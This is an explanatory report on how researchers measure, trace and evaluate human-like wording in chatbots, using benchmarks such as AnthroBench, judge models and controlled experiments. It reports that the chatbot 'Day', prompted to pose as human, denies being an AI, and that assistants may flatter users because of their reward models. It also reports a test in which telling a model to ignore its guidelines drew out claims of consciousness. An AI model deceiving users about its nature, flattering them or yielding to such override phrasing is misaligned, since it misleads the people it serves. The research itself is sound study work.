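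Four students validated HumT by reading 60 chatbot outputs and 60 web texts and marking whether each seemed more likely to come from a human-like entity. They agreed substantially (Fleiss' kappa was above 0.6). The texts that most of them marked as human-like had significantly higher scores, and the sign of the score matched their answers more often than chance. However, the students already knew the project, and the question they answered was close to what the formula uses GPT-2 to estimate. The study shows that HumT measures tone as its developers understand it, but not that ordinary users would see a high-scoring system as more human.

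HumT also seems to measure informality and closeness as much as humanness. High-scoring texts contain more pronouns, especially "I", and more warm words, while low-scoring texts contain more long words and analytical language. Cheng and colleagues built related scores by changing the phrases compared, such as "My friend said" and "The stranger said" for social closeness. Across chatbot outputs, HumT had a correlation of 0.87 with closeness and −0.80 with social status. Some of this overlap may arise because all the scores come from the same model and nearly the same formula, but 0.87 is high enough that a change in HumT could just reflect a change in formality.

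A team that uses HumT should compare answers to the same prompts, because the topic affects the score. Answers about life advice scored higher than answers about coding, so a product could appear to become more human-like just because its users began asking about their relationships. The 300-character limit means that HumT does not score the end of a long reply, which is where many assistants put their offers of further help. Because the result is a single number, a team cannot tell from it whether a system has started claiming to have had a childhood or is just using more contractions. HumT is fast enough that Cheng and colleagues scored each of their datasets, with up to 100,000 texts, in under ten hours on one graphics processor. They used the scores to compare assistant output with web text, and later as a training signal.

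### Judge models

A judge model can separately label behaviours that a single score combines. The reviewer gives it a definition of the behaviour, the user's message and the system's reply, and it outputs a yes or no, often with a short explanation. It can label "Moving house stressed me out too" as a claim to a personal history even though no particular word marks it as one.

The wording of the instructions affects the labels. In AnthroBench, Ibrahim and colleagues asked the judges whether a system *claims* traits such as sentience and whether it *demonstrates* social behaviours such as empathy. In pilot tests, giving the judges examples of both correct and incorrect matches led to more false positives, while giving only examples of what does not count made the labels more precise. They also instructed the judges to take statements at face value and ignore claims about anyone other than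 the system.

Ibrahim and colleagues compared labels from three judge models with those from human raters. The table gives some of the results. Precision normally means the share of a judge's "yes" labels that are correct, but the figures here average the precision of the "yes" and "no" labels, weighted by how common each label is.

| Behaviour | How often human raters agreed | Krippendorff's alpha | Weighted precision of the judges' majority label |
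|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit reference to a relationship with the user | 96% | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Personal relationships | 92% | 0.49 | 0.96 |
| Personal history | 87% | 0.62 | 0.91 |
| Validation of the user | 70% | 0.27 | 0.81 |
| Sentience | 69% | 0.27 | 0.81 |
| Empathy | 56% | 0.11 | 0.64 |

The first row is the least informative, despite its near-perfect scores. Very few replies explicitly described a friendship or romance with the user, so raters could agree 96% of the time mainly by answering "no", and the judges could match them in the same way. After correcting for this, little agreement remained (alpha = 0.10). For a rare behaviour, a team needs to know the precision of the "yes" labels alone, which a weighted average can hide.

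Empathy is difficult for a different reason, which is that it is common but people disagree about what counts. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) had a language model label the values expressed in chatbot replies, then had three people check 100 examples of each value. At least one of the three accepted the label in 99% of the examples for violence but only 38% for empathy. The researchers suspect that people expect empathy from every chatbot and mention it only when a reply goes "above and beyond". If so, a team has to decide whether to count routine sympathy or only the unusual kind, and define empathy accordingly.

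Judges from different companies can also fail on different behaviours. For sentience, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a weighted precision of only 0.52, compared with 0.79 for GPT-4 Turbo and 0.81 for Gemini 1.5 Flash. A majority vote scored 0.81, but it beat the best single judge on just one of the 13 behaviours, by only 0.01. Its main benefit is that a team doesn't need to know in advance which judge is weak.

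### Questionnaires

A questionnaire measures perceived human-likeness directly. Bartneck and colleagues published the Godspeed questionnaire in 2009 for studies of robots, and researchers still use it for chatbots. In the version Ibrahim and colleagues used, people rate a system from 1 to 5 on four scales: fake to natural, machine-like to human-like, unconscious to conscious, and artificial to lifelike. The researchers dropped a fifth scale because it assumes the system has a body.

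The ratings cover everything the user experienced, including the name, the speed of the replies and the look of the chat window, so they can reveal a problem that a text label would miss, but they cannot show which feature caused the impression. The scales are also open to interpretation. A user may choose "natural" because the chatbot writes well, or "conscious" without seriously believing that it has experiences.

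Some researchers therefore add a less direct measure by asking users to describe the chatbot in a few sentences and running AnthroScore on the descriptions, which is close to its intended use. A user who would never tick "conscious" might still describe the chatbot the way people describe a colleague.

### AnthroBench, step by step

AnthroBench combines several of these instruments. Ibrahim and colleagues presented it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. It covers 14 behaviours in four categories:

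- personhood: sentience, a personal history, personal relationships and first-person pronouns;
- internal states: desires, emotions and agency;
- physical embodiment: a body, movement and sensory input;
- relationship-building: empathy, validation, relatability and explicit references to a friendship or romance with the user.

A run goes as follows.

1. It starts from 120 casual questions that the researchers wrote, 30 per category, such as "What was your favourite thing to do as a child?" They used Gemini 1.5 Pro to adapt each question to eight scenarios, which gave 960 opening prompts. Two scenarios concern friendship, two life coaching, two career development and two general planning. In one version of the childhood question, the user has just run a first 5k and remembers being barely able to run around a playground.
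2. A second language model plays the user. Its instructions tell it to write short, natural messages, stay on topic and avoid flattering the chatbot.
3. The simulated user and the system under test exchange messages for five turns. This produces 4,800 replies per system.
4. Three judge models from different companies label every reply for 13 of the behaviours. Each judge does this three times, and its most frequent answer counts as its vote. A simple word search counts the pronouns.
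5. A behaviour counts as present if at least two of the three judges vote for it. The result is a profile that shows how often each behaviour occurred.

Step 4 requires 561,600 ratings per system. The judges nearly always gave the same answer all three times, so Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that one rating per judge would be enough, which would reduce the number of ratings by two-thirds.

The simulated user is the part most open to doubt. Crowdworkers who read 290 of the conversations found it convincing as a person, giving it an average Godspeed score of 4.46, compared with 3.47 for the chatbots, but it may not behave like a particular product's customers. When the researchers switched to other models, or made the user needier or more hostile, the frequencies changed but the order of the four categories stayed the same. A team can therefore compare two systems only if it tests both with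 the same simulated user.

AnthroBench's opening questions are also designed to provoke the behaviours. If a system claims a childhood in 3% of AnthroBench replies, the rate among customers asking about their bills is probably far lower. To estimate that rate, a team would have to run the judges on its own conversations, which the published code allows.

### What the first run found

Ibrahim and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Mistral Large. All four date from 2024, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest. The four systems had very similar profiles. Relationship-building was the most common category, and first-person pronouns and validation of the user each appeared in more than half of each system's replies. Claims to have a body or a family were much rarer. Ibrahim and colleagues think this may be because developers train systems to avoid such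 claims while encouraging a friendly manner.

Friendship and life coaching produced the most human-like behaviour of the four settings. A general-purpose assistant that seems restrained when helping to plan a trip may therefore be much less restrained with a lonely user.

For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came after the first turn. A test with only one message and one reply would have missed those appearances. This is weaker evidence that human-likeness builds up over a conversation. If a rare behaviour were equally likely at every turn, about 80% of its first appearances in a five-turn conversation would still come after the first turn.

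The researchers also found that human-like behaviour was more likely after a reply that already showed it, especially for rare behaviours such as claims to have a body. They suggest that one such reply may set a pattern for the rest of the conversation. Another possible explanation is that the topic stays the same, since a user who asks about the chatbot's childhood will probably ask a follow-up question.

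In *Beyond Small Talk*, Kwok, Ning and colleagues (2026) separate these possibilities better by controlling what the user reveals. They gave models equally personal messages after different conversation histories. In one, the user had opened up gradually, and in another the user had discussed painful subjects from the start. They then scored the replies with AnthroBench's definitions and two other tests. The replies differed with the history, most clearly in whether the model accepted or challenged the user's view of the situation. Most of the differences were smaller but still detectable after four turns of lighter conversation. Reviewers who sample single replies from the middle of conversations need to keep the earlier messages to explain such differences.

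### Does the score predict what people think?

Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether the behaviours AnthroBench measures affect real users by recruiting 1,101 adults to talk to one of two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro for 10 to 20 minutes. One version had a system prompt instructing it to use "I", claim feelings and a body, and form friendships, while the other's prompt prohibited all of this. The first version showed far more of the behaviours when evaluated with AnthroBench. Every participant knew that the chatbot was an AI.

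| Godspeed scale (1 to 5) | Highly human-like version | Restricted version |
|---|---|---|
| Fake to natural | 4.20 | 3.71 |
| Artificial to lifelike | 3.97 | 3.06 |
| Machine-like to human-like | 3.99 | 3.01 |
| Unconscious to conscious | 3.83 | 3.23 |
| Average | 4.00 | 3.25 |

The paper describes the difference in the averages as 14.9%. This fits the gap of about 0.75 points as a share of the five-point scale, but the increase is about 23% relative to the lower average of 3.25. The reported test statistic implies that if one person from each group is picked at random, the one who used the highly human-like version will have given the higher rating about 71% of the time, with ties counting as half.

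The effect on participants' own descriptions of the chatbot was much weaker. By AnthroScore, the median description was about four times as likely to frame the chatbot as human than as non-human in the first group, and three times as likely in the second. The difference was statistically significant, but the same random comparison gives only about 52%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Either the wording changed what people reported more than how they thought, or AnthroScore is too crude for texts of three or four sentences.

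The restricted version still averaged 3.23 on the scale from unconscious to conscious, slightly above the midpoint, even though it was instructed not to claim sentience. Removing human-like expressions reduced the impression of consciousness but did not eliminate it, as expected if fluent conversation alone makes a system seem somewhat human.

The experiment is good evidence that a very large change in wording changes perceptions. But it altered all the behaviours at once, so it cannot show which mattered, or whether users would notice the smaller changes a company is likely to make. It also did not measure dependence, overreliance or any other harm.

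### Newer models

No one appears to have published AnthroBench scores for the leading models of 2026. Recent studies have mostly used the test on open models, whose weights anyone can download. For example, Arora and colleagues fine-tuned models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral families to express values such as honesty, privacy or humour, and found that every value they tried increased human-like language. These results are useful for studying training, but they cannot replace testing the model a company uses.

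For newer commercial systems, the closest substitute is the narrower *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2026), which tests how models respond to users who seek companionship. It uses 368 prompts covering 31 behaviours and classifies each reply as companionship-reinforcing, boundary-maintaining or neutral. The models tested include GPT5-mini, o4-mini and Claude-4. INTIMA suits a company worried about emotional dependence, but most of it is irrelevant to a coding assistant or a help desk.

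Some researchers treat a high human-likeness score as a success rather than a warning. *Toward Anthropomorphic Dialogue* (2026), for example, presents a framework for training chatbots to sound more human, although it also recommends that deployed systems disclose that they are AI. A team should check whether the researchers wanted to raise or lower the score before comparing a published result with its own.

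### When the behaviour is rare

The most worrying expressions are often the rarest, and for these even a good judge model produces mostly false alarms. Suppose that 1% of a system's replies claim a personal history. The judge catches 90% of those claims (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 95% of the other replies (its specificity). For 10,000 replies, the results would be:

| | Judge flags the reply | Judge passes the reply | Total |
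|---|---|---|---|
| Claims a personal history | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Does not | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flags, or about 15%, are correct. The judge wrongly flags only a small share of harmless replies, but harmless replies outnumber harmful ones 99 to 1. For half the flags to be correct, the judge's specificity would have to be about 99.1%.

A validation study can easily hide how often a judge's flags are wrong in the deployed product. Researchers often add extra examples of rare behaviours to their test sample, as Ibrahim and colleagues did, because a random sample would contain too few to study. If half the replies in the sample contained the behaviour, about 95% of the same judge's flags would be correct, but that percentage would be much lower in the product, where the behaviour is rarer.

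False alarms also make improvements hard to see. If the company halves the number of invented personal histories, the judge's flags fall only from 585 to about 543, a 7% drop that a manager could reasonably dismiss as noise.

Epidemiologists have a standard correction for imperfect tests. The true rate is roughly the share of flagged replies minus the false-alarm rate, divided by the sensitivity minus the false-alarm rate. Here that gives (5.85% − 5%) / (90% − 5%) = 1%, which is correct. But the correction is unreliable when the behaviour is rare. If the team wrongly believed that the false-alarm rate was 6%, the estimated true rate would be below zero. Checking the judge on 500 harmless replies would leave the false-alarm rate uncertain by about two percentage points either way, twice the rate the team wants to measure.

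Combining judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If three judges with the accuracy above made independent errors, a majority vote would raise the share of flags that are correct from 15% to about 58%. But in AnthroBench, the majority vote was rarely better than the best single judge, which suggests that all the judges get the same ambiguous replies wrong.

For rare behaviours, the judge therefore works better as a filter, with people reading everything it flags. In this example, reviewers would read 585 replies instead of 10,000 and find 90 of the 100 invented histories. They should also read a random sample of the replies that passed, to check that the judge isn't missing one kind of claim entirely. The confirmed cases give the team a usable count and the sentences it needs to work out where the behaviour comes from.

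## Tracing human-like text to the design choice behind it

Once reviewers have confirmed that a system produces a certain expression, the team still needs to know which design choice to change. For example, the utility company's assistant produced "I'm so sorry!" for a customer who had moved house. The sentence could come from the model's training, an instruction in the system prompt to be caring, a stored note about the move, or the customer's own remark that moving had been stressful. Since nobody can tell which from the reply alone, the team has to change one of these, keep the rest fixed, and see whether the sentence appears less often.

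### Changing one layer at a time

The team takes a few hundred real customer messages, each with the conversation before it, and uses the current product to generate a reply to each one. It then changes one layer and generates replies to the same messages, with the same model version and settings. Reviewers or a judge model label both sets without knowing which is which, and the team compares how often each label appears in the two sets.

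Language models produce words partly at random, so comparing one reply from each version reveals almost nothing. If an apology appears in 30% of 200 replies from one version and 20% of 200 from the other, the true difference could plausibly be from 2 to 18 percentage points. With 1,000 replies from each version, the range narrows to about 6 to 14. One reply to each of 200 messages is also better evidence than 200 replies to one message, because that message may be unusual.

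| Layer | Comparison that isolates it | Who can usually run it |
|---|---|---|
| General training text | Models trained on different text but otherwise alike | The developer |
| Post-training as a whole | The same model before and after post-training | The developer, or anyone if both versions are public |
| Preference data | The same model trained on different sets of answer pairs | The developer, or anyone with an open model |
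| Character training | The same model with and without it | The developer |
| System prompt and persona | The prompt on or off, or with one instruction deleted | The deployer |
| Memory | Stored notes included or withheld | The deployer |
| Interface | Identical replies under different names, pictures or delays | The deployer |
| The user's framing | The same request in different words | Anyone |

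The team has to measure the effect of interface changes differently from that of other design choices. A new avatar doesn't change the text, so the team has to ask users for their impressions instead of counting human-like expressions.

Comparing two finished assistants is a poor substitute for any of these tests because the assistants usually differ in several layers at once. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) reports large differences in how models answer psychological questionnaires, but notes that such comparisons do not show which difference in training or deployment produced them.

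### General training text and post-training

Cheng and colleagues found that assistants' output scored higher than ordinary web text on HumT, a measure of human-like tone. Because models learn from web text before post-training, the researchers took this as a sign that post-training makes the tone more human-like.

The comparison is suggestive but not a controlled test. The web text covers many subjects and genres, while the assistants were answering somebody, and a person answering a question is more likely to write "you" and "I" than a person writing a product page. Cheng and colleagues mention this conversational context. Web text is also what a model learns from rather than what it produces. A base model (one that has not yet had post-training) might well give human-like answers to questions, since people's answers to the same prompts scored higher than the assistants' did. The proper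 test is to give the same prompts to one model before and after post-training.

Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, did this with OLMo 2, a small open model whose developers released a version from each stage of training. She gave every version the same set of test items and counted how often the output referred to itself as an AI in the first person.

| Version of OLMo 2 | Outputs with a first-person reference to being an AI |
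|---|---|
| Base model | 1.8% |
| After training on example dialogues | 31.1% |
| After training on preference data | 33.5% |
| Finished assistant | 33.8% |

Nearly all of the change came from the example dialogues, in which an assistant answers a user well. Consistent with this, the phrase "As an AI language model" appears about 2,700 times per billion tokens (pieces of words) in the example dialogues, compared with about 0.3 times per billion in a close approximation of the model's general training text.

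General training text still had some effect. Šekrst also tested Pythia, a base model whose developers collected its training text before chatbot transcripts were common. Of 42,500 Pythia outputs, 62 contained a first-person AI reference, all of them accidental. The OLMo base model did better, but 74% of its first-person AI references were responses to prompts to continue a story about a chatbot. It had learned to write a chatbot character from newer web text, but not to use that character by default.

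Different statements from the same model can also have different sources. When Šekrst prompted the finished OLMo assistant to write a diary entry as itself, 24 of 25 entries described a human day, with details such as a walk by a river or a jog through a park. She accepts the simple explanation that the model learned what a diary contains from people's diaries. The invented jog therefore probably came from general training text that post-training had not overridden, whereas the standard denial of consciousness came from post-training. A statement like "Moving house stressed me out too" seems more likely to come from general training text.

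The input format also matters. Chat systems wrap each message in hidden markers that show whose turn it is. When Šekrst removed these markers, first-person AI references in the finished assistant's output fell from 33.8% to 5.2%. A company that hosts an open model should therefore check that it is using the right format before blaming the training. The models tested are tiny by commercial standards (at most 1.4 billion parameters), so the percentages will not carry over to a leading assistant, though the method would.

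Some effects of post-training are common across laboratories, while others vary between them. Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026), in *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, gave questionnaire items to 67 models from 11 organisations before and after post-training. Agreement with warm statements, such as "even little things can make me happy", rose in 62 of the 67. Agreement with statements about distress, loss of control and personal flaws barely changed on average, but it rose sharply in models from some laboratories and fell sharply in models from others. Questionnaire answers are not the same as spontaneous wording, so this is only indirect evidence about what a help desk's customers would see.

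Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), in *Gemma Needs Help*, gave models impossible puzzles and rejected every answer. Google's Gemma 3 27B produced outbursts such as "I am clearly failing spectacularly at this problem", while models outside the Gemma and Gemini families almost never did.

To find the source of distressed replies, Soligo and colleagues compared Gemma, Qwen and OLMo before and after post-training. Base models do not reliably follow a chat format, so the researchers gave every model the same partly written replies and scored only the continuations. When the partial reply was neutral, the Gemma base model expressed strong frustration in 2% of continuations and the post-trained Gemma in 6%. The post-trained Qwen and OLMo never did. The partial replies came from conversations in which the post-trained Gemma had already expressed distress. The researchers paraphrased them to remove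 Gemma's style, but this selection may still have exaggerated the post-trained Gemma's rate. Even so, a deployer should not assume that post-training affected its own model in the same way as another company's.

### Preference data, reward models and character training

The OLMo results and two findings about preferences suggest that routine friendliness is more likely to come from the example dialogues than from preference data. People tended to choose the answers with lower HumT scores, except in greetings. Cheng and colleagues also trained a Llama 3 model on 500 ordinary preference pairs, chosen without regard to tone, and its output became less human-like. This is one of the few controlled tests of preference data, and the result is the opposite of what the common explanation predicts, which is that people prefer warm answers and training passes on the preference.

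Preference data may encourage other human-like qualities, though. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann et al., 2025) presents a method for identifying them. A judge model marks which of two answers shows more of a trait, such as confidence, and the program checks how often people chose that answer. The resulting score, from −1 to 1, combines agreement beyond chance with the share of pairs in which the judge could pick an answer.

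In data from Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two answers, the score relating votes to a trait was 0.10 for confident statements and −0.05 for acknowledging limits or uncertainty. The votes may therefore encourage models to sound like experts, the trait that seems most relevant to overreliance. Ending with a follow-up question scored −0.03, so these votes are an unlikely source of "How are you feeling?" These correlations are small, and Findeis and colleagues state that their method cannot establish causes. For example, voters may have chosen the confident answers because they were correct.

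Many developers train a reward model on preference data to predict which answers people would prefer, then use its scores to guide the language model's further training. The reward model can add its own biases. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that reward models favour jargon and vague statements more than people do, but favour agreeable answers about as much as people do. If an assistant flatters its users, its reward model may be reproducing human preferences accurately, in which case a more accurate reward model would not reduce the flattery.

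Other experiments show that training can deliberately produce or remove human-like wording. Ishikawa and Ikeda (2026), in *When AI Says It Feels*, rewarded a model for expressing feelings, intentions and self-awareness, and the model expressed them more. Soligo and colleagues trained Gemma on 280 pairs of calm and frustrated answers, which reduced the share of highly frustrated replies from 35% to 0.3%. However, a successful fix does not show what originally caused the problem, because the training might have suppressed the frustrated replies whatever their cause.

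Searching the training data for a phrase can also miss the cause. In *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning* (2026), researchers trained models mainly on a depressed person's choices, such as staying in bed, rather than on negative statements about oneself. The models still produced such statements.

Character training is post-training meant to give a model a particular personality or set of values. Developers have published little controlled evidence about it, but accidents suggest that its effects can spread. Findeis and colleagues cite OpenAI's account of models that mentioned goblins too often because of flawed personality training. Arora and colleagues provide better evidence. They found that training open models to express values, even privacy, increased human-like language in general.

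Outsiders studying the best-known commercial assistants can do little more than compare the developers' published intentions with the models' output. In its constitution for Claude, for example, Anthropic asks the model to express uncertainty about whether it is conscious. OLMo had no such instruction, and Šekrst found that only 12 of its 1,250 answers began with hedging. This is consistent with hedging about consciousness being a trained policy, but she did not test Claude, and the two models differ in many other ways.

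### System prompt, persona and memory

A system prompt is the easiest layer to test, and it can have a very large effect. Ibrahim and colleagues made both their highly human-like and their restricted chatbots from one model by changing only the prompt. But a prompt does not always override training. When Soligo and colleagues added reassurance to Gemma's prompts, including a statement that it was "naturally calm and centered", 10.5% of its replies still showed strong frustration.

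It is harder to tell which part of a persona produced which wording. Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026), in *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, built a companion chatbot called Day and had 22 adults chat with it for about a month. They prompted the model to keep a consistent character, refer to past conversations, use casual, friend-like language, show curiosity about the participant's life and present itself as human. They attribute Day's natural turn-taking, fitting emotional responses and mirroring of the participant's language to the underlying model instead.

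The designers describe what they asked for, but they did not remove instructions one at a time to test the effect of each. A model instructed to write like a friend will probably produce emotional responses even if the instructions don't mention them, because friends write that way. To test this, Yun and colleagues would have had to remove the instruction to use a friend-like tone and check whether the emotional responses remained.

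Some of Day's output is easy to trace. One version had instructions to "get bored" and change the subject, and it produced "Well I'm bored talking about heavy stuff now honestly." Participants described this version as having "a mind of its own", although the boredom came from the designers' prompt. In another conversation, Day's output mentioned leftover pizza, and the participant asked how an AI could eat pizza. Day replied, "I'm not AI, I'm just Day". The denial follows directly from the instruction to pose as human. The model seems to have added the pizza to fit that role, so a deployer who filtered out the word "pizza" would soon have to filter out similar details, such as lunch and coffee.

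Memory is the layer with the least direct evidence. Day always had it, so we can't tell from the study what the model would have produced without it. Day's memory also held more than a list of facts. Before each session, a second model read the whole chat history and wrote a profile of the participant, some remembered details, advice on how to communicate with that person, and goals for the conversation. Any of these could make the next reply more personal, so a team should test the stored facts separately from the stored advice on tone.

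Memory also affects whether a statement is true. "You mentioned last week that you were moving" is accurate if the system has retrieved a note from last week, and made up otherwise. Reviewers need a log of the exact text the model received, or they will label both cases the same way.

### Name, photo and written style

In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, Reani, He and Bao (2026) had 1,256 people ask a simulated financial adviser how to invest their savings. The adviser was called either "David" or a bot code, had either a photo of a man or a picture of a computer, and communicated in either a human-like or a machine-like style. The study tested all eight combinations. Afterwards, participants rated how human the adviser seemed on a seven-point scale.

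The human-like style raised the average rating by 0.29 points, the photo by 0.20 and the name by 0.01, each with a margin of error of nearly 0.2 points. This is reasonable evidence that style matters more than a name, but the difference between style and photo could easily be due to chance. All the effects were small. Together, the eight designs explained only 1.6% of the variation in ratings, and most of it came from differences between participants and other factors.

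"Style" also covered more than wording. The human-like version included small talk and a friendly tone, but it also paused and showed dots on the screen to suggest thinking. The experiment cannot show whether the wording or the pause with dots made the difference. It also did not vary emoji. In most products emoji are part of the output, so a team should trace them like any other wording.

The features may interact in ways the averages don't show. When the adviser already had a human name and photo, switching from machine-like to human-like style raised the rating by 0.65 points. The average increase across all four combinations was 0.29, so if the groups were of equal size, the increase in the other three averaged only about 0.17. The 0.65 difference is one of only two out of 28 that were statistically significant, so it is probably an overestimate. But it is a reason not to assume that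 a feature has the same effect in every design.

### The user's own framing

The way users phrase a question can also bring out human-like wording. Šekrst's tests show this most clearly because she kept the model and the question the same. When she asked the finished OLMo assistant "Are you conscious?", 2 of 25 answers claimed that it was. That number rose to 9 when she also demanded one word and no hedging, and to 19 when she told it to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly.

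Ayad and Mitra (2026), in *Implicit Humanization in Everyday LLM Moral Judgments*, studied a subtler kind of framing. Somebody who asks a chatbot "Was I wrong?" after a family argument treats it, at least for the moment, as able to make moral judgments. Ayad and Mitra generated 690 such questions about everyday disputes and gave them to four models. None of the models explicitly refused. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a clear verdict in about 65% of its replies, while the other three more often offered perspectives without a verdict.

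The results fit the idea that these questions draw out human-like replies, but the study had no comparison group of neutral questions. The models might have produced just as many human-like cues if asked to list the ways each relative could see the argument. The study does show that human-likeness varied by model even when the questions were the same. The share of replies with first-person pronouns ranged from 12% for GPT-4.1 Mini to 84% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Yet GPT-4.1 Mini had the highest HumT score, so a team could reach opposite conclusions about which model was more human-like depending on what it measured.

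Karami and colleagues tried five ways of provoking human-like output from older GPT models. Role-play was particularly effective, while technical questions mostly led the models to state their limits and emotional questions led them to express empathy. But the questions differed in content as well as form. One role-play prompt asked for the joy of a child on Christmas morning, so a reply without any feeling would have failed. Results from such prompts, like those from AnthroBench's opening questions, are a poor guide to normal use.

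### When two layers act together

Changing one layer at a time can mislead a team if the layers affect each other. In an invented example, the utility company tests its assistant with the persona prompt on or off and memory on or off. The persona prompt tells the model to be warm and caring, and the memory contains notes from earlier contacts, such as "customer found the move stressful". The team generates 500 replies for each of the four combinations and counts those with a sentence of sympathy.

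| | Memory off | Memory on |
|---|---|---|
| Persona prompt off | 4% | 6% |
| Persona prompt on | 10% | 40% |

A team that starts with both features off and turns on one at a time will find that the persona adds 6 percentage points and memory adds 2. It will expect a rate of about 12% with both on, and may decide that neither is worth changing, even though the rate in the real product, which has both on, is 40%.

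A team that starts from the real product and removes one feature at a time will make a different mistake. Turning off memory reduces the 40% rate by 30 points, and turning off the persona reduces it by 34. If the team tests only one of these features, it will blame that feature for most of the problem. If it tests each separately and adds the results, it will attribute 64 points to the two features, which is more than the entire rate.

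In the full table, the persona adds 6 points without memory and 34 points with it, an interaction of 28 points. This is probably because the persona makes the model's replies sympathetic and the memory supplies details to sympathize with. If so, the company could keep both features and stop passing notes about customers' feelings to the model. Neither one-at-a-time test would have suggested this change.

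Interactions take more data to measure than simple differences because they depend on four uncertain rates. The 28-point estimate has a margin of error of about 6 points either way with 500 replies per condition, and it would be about 18 with 50. Testing every combination of seven layers would take 128 conditions, so a team should test pairs that plausibly interact, such as persona and memory, or persona and emotional messages from users.

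### What a deployer can trace without access to training

A company that rents a model can test its own system prompt, persona, memory and interface, and how its customers phrase their requests. It can also remove its own contributions and measure how much human-like text remains. In the example, sympathy still appears in 4% of replies with the persona and memory off. If the company has also removed the rest of its system prompt and used neutral customer messages, the remaining sympathy comes from the provider's side.

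The company cannot break this remainder down further. It may come from general training text, example dialogues, preference data, character training or hidden instructions from the provider. Switching to another provider's model will show whether the wording is specific to the current one, but not which stage of training produced it. The company should use a fixed model version during the test if the provider offers one, because an update halfway through could look like the effect of a new prompt.

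Studies of open models can suggest which design choice led to a closed model's human-like text, but they cannot confirm it. Plisiecki and colleagues found warm self-description after nearly every post-training run, so it is probably present in commercial assistants too. Expressions of distress vary too much between laboratories' models to support a similar guess.

Asking the assistant why it apologised does not help. A reply such as "I apologised because I was trained to be empathetic" may be correct, but it is generated text that comes from the same layers the team is trying to separate. Šekrst found that changing the question can easily change a model's description of itself. The company would learn more by deleting the word "caring" from its system prompt and counting the apologies again.

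## What human-like features do to users

A team that has traced an expression to a design choice can usually change the expression, but it may not know whether the change would help anyone. Researchers have studied what users think of more human-like systems, how they use them and how they fare afterwards. Most experiments compare a chatbot designed to seem more human with one designed to seem less so. The chatbots ran on models that are now at least a year old, so the size of the effects may have changed.

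### Human-likeness as a whole

*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest tests so far. In the first, 1,100 people in ten countries spent about four minutes chatting with GPT-4o in their own language on everyday subjects such as food. The researchers then asked them what had made the chatbot seem human or not. About 32% of participants mentioned the flow of the conversation, 24% its grasp of their perspective and 22.5% the speed of its replies. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness.

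Yet when asked directly about consciousness in a questionnaire, 75% of the same people rated the chatbot as at least somewhat conscious. The question probably gave many of them the idea.

The percentages for the open answers are rough, because a language model labelled the answers and even the human coders often disagreed on the labels (average kappa 0.28). But the gap between a third of participants and fewer than one in 200 is too large to be due to labelling errors.

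The second experiment had 2,400 participants, 400 each from the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil. The researchers varied two bundles of features, design and sociability. The design bundle included uneven reply speed and length, an informal tone with emoji, a human picture and a name such as Alex. The sociability bundle included warmth, empathy, follow-up questions and adapting to the user's style. Each participant used a chatbot with both bundles, one of them or neither.

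On a five-point scale, people rated the chatbot with both bundles 0.386 points more human-like than the chatbot with neither. The design bundle alone added 0.204 points and the sociability bundle alone added 0.181, so their effects seem to add up. AnthroBench's validation found a gap more than twice as large on a similar scale, but its more human-like version also claimed to have feelings and a body. Ratings of intelligence, competence and consciousness did not change significantly.

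Trust did not change either. To measure it, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues gave each participant 100 points, worth real money, and let them send some to the chatbot. The amount sent tripled, and the chatbot decided how much to return. People sent almost exactly the same amount to the most and least human-like versions (d = 0.002, where d is the difference in standard deviations). The sample was large enough to rule out even a small effect (d = 0.2).

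The game result is good evidence against a general increase in trust, but the game tests only one kind of trust. Participants knew that the chatbot was trying to maximise its own points, so they were judging whether it would share, not whether its medical advice was correct. Self-reported trust did not rise overall either, which strengthens the result. However, the conversations were about harmless topics, and people may respond differently to a human-like system when they are ill or in debt.

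People sent more messages to the most human-like version (d = 0.25). If we picked one user of each version at random, the user of the more human-like one would have sent more messages about 57% of the time. Part of this difference may be politeness, since the more sociable version asked follow-up questions and people answered them.

Some effects differed between countries. In Brazil, human-like features made people more willing to use the chatbot again and more likely to see it as a friend and to report trusting it. In Japan, the design bundle on its own had the opposite effect on all three. However, each version had only about 100 users per country, enough to reliably detect only effects of about d = 0.40 or more. The researchers also made 108 comparisons (three versions against the baseline, on six outcomes, in six countries), of which about five would look significant by chance, and they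 describe the country results as exploratory. A company with Japanese customers therefore has good reason to test its design in Japan, but not to assume that a friendly name will put people off.

### Warmth, empathy and accuracy

In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tried to separate several features that the sociability bundle combined. They prompted Gemini 2.0 to show minimal, medium or maximal amounts of two traits at a time. The traits were warmth and competence for 58 participants, and cognitive empathy (recognising what someone feels) and affective empathy (sharing the feeling) for the other 57. Each participant had 18 interactions, for a total of more than 2,000, and rated every combination on seven-point scales.

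| Trait raised from minimal to maximal | Human-likeness | Trust | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | +1.31 | +0.60 | +0.53 |
| Competence | no significant effect | +2.31 | +3.02 |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.37 | +0.50 | +0.87 |
| Affective empathy | +0.49 | no significant effect | no significant effect |

Warmth had the largest effect on human-likeness, while competence had by far the largest effect on trust. Almost all of the benefit of warmth came from raising it from minimal to medium. Raising it from medium to maximal made no significant difference to human-likeness or trust, so a very warm assistant may gain nothing over a moderately warm one.

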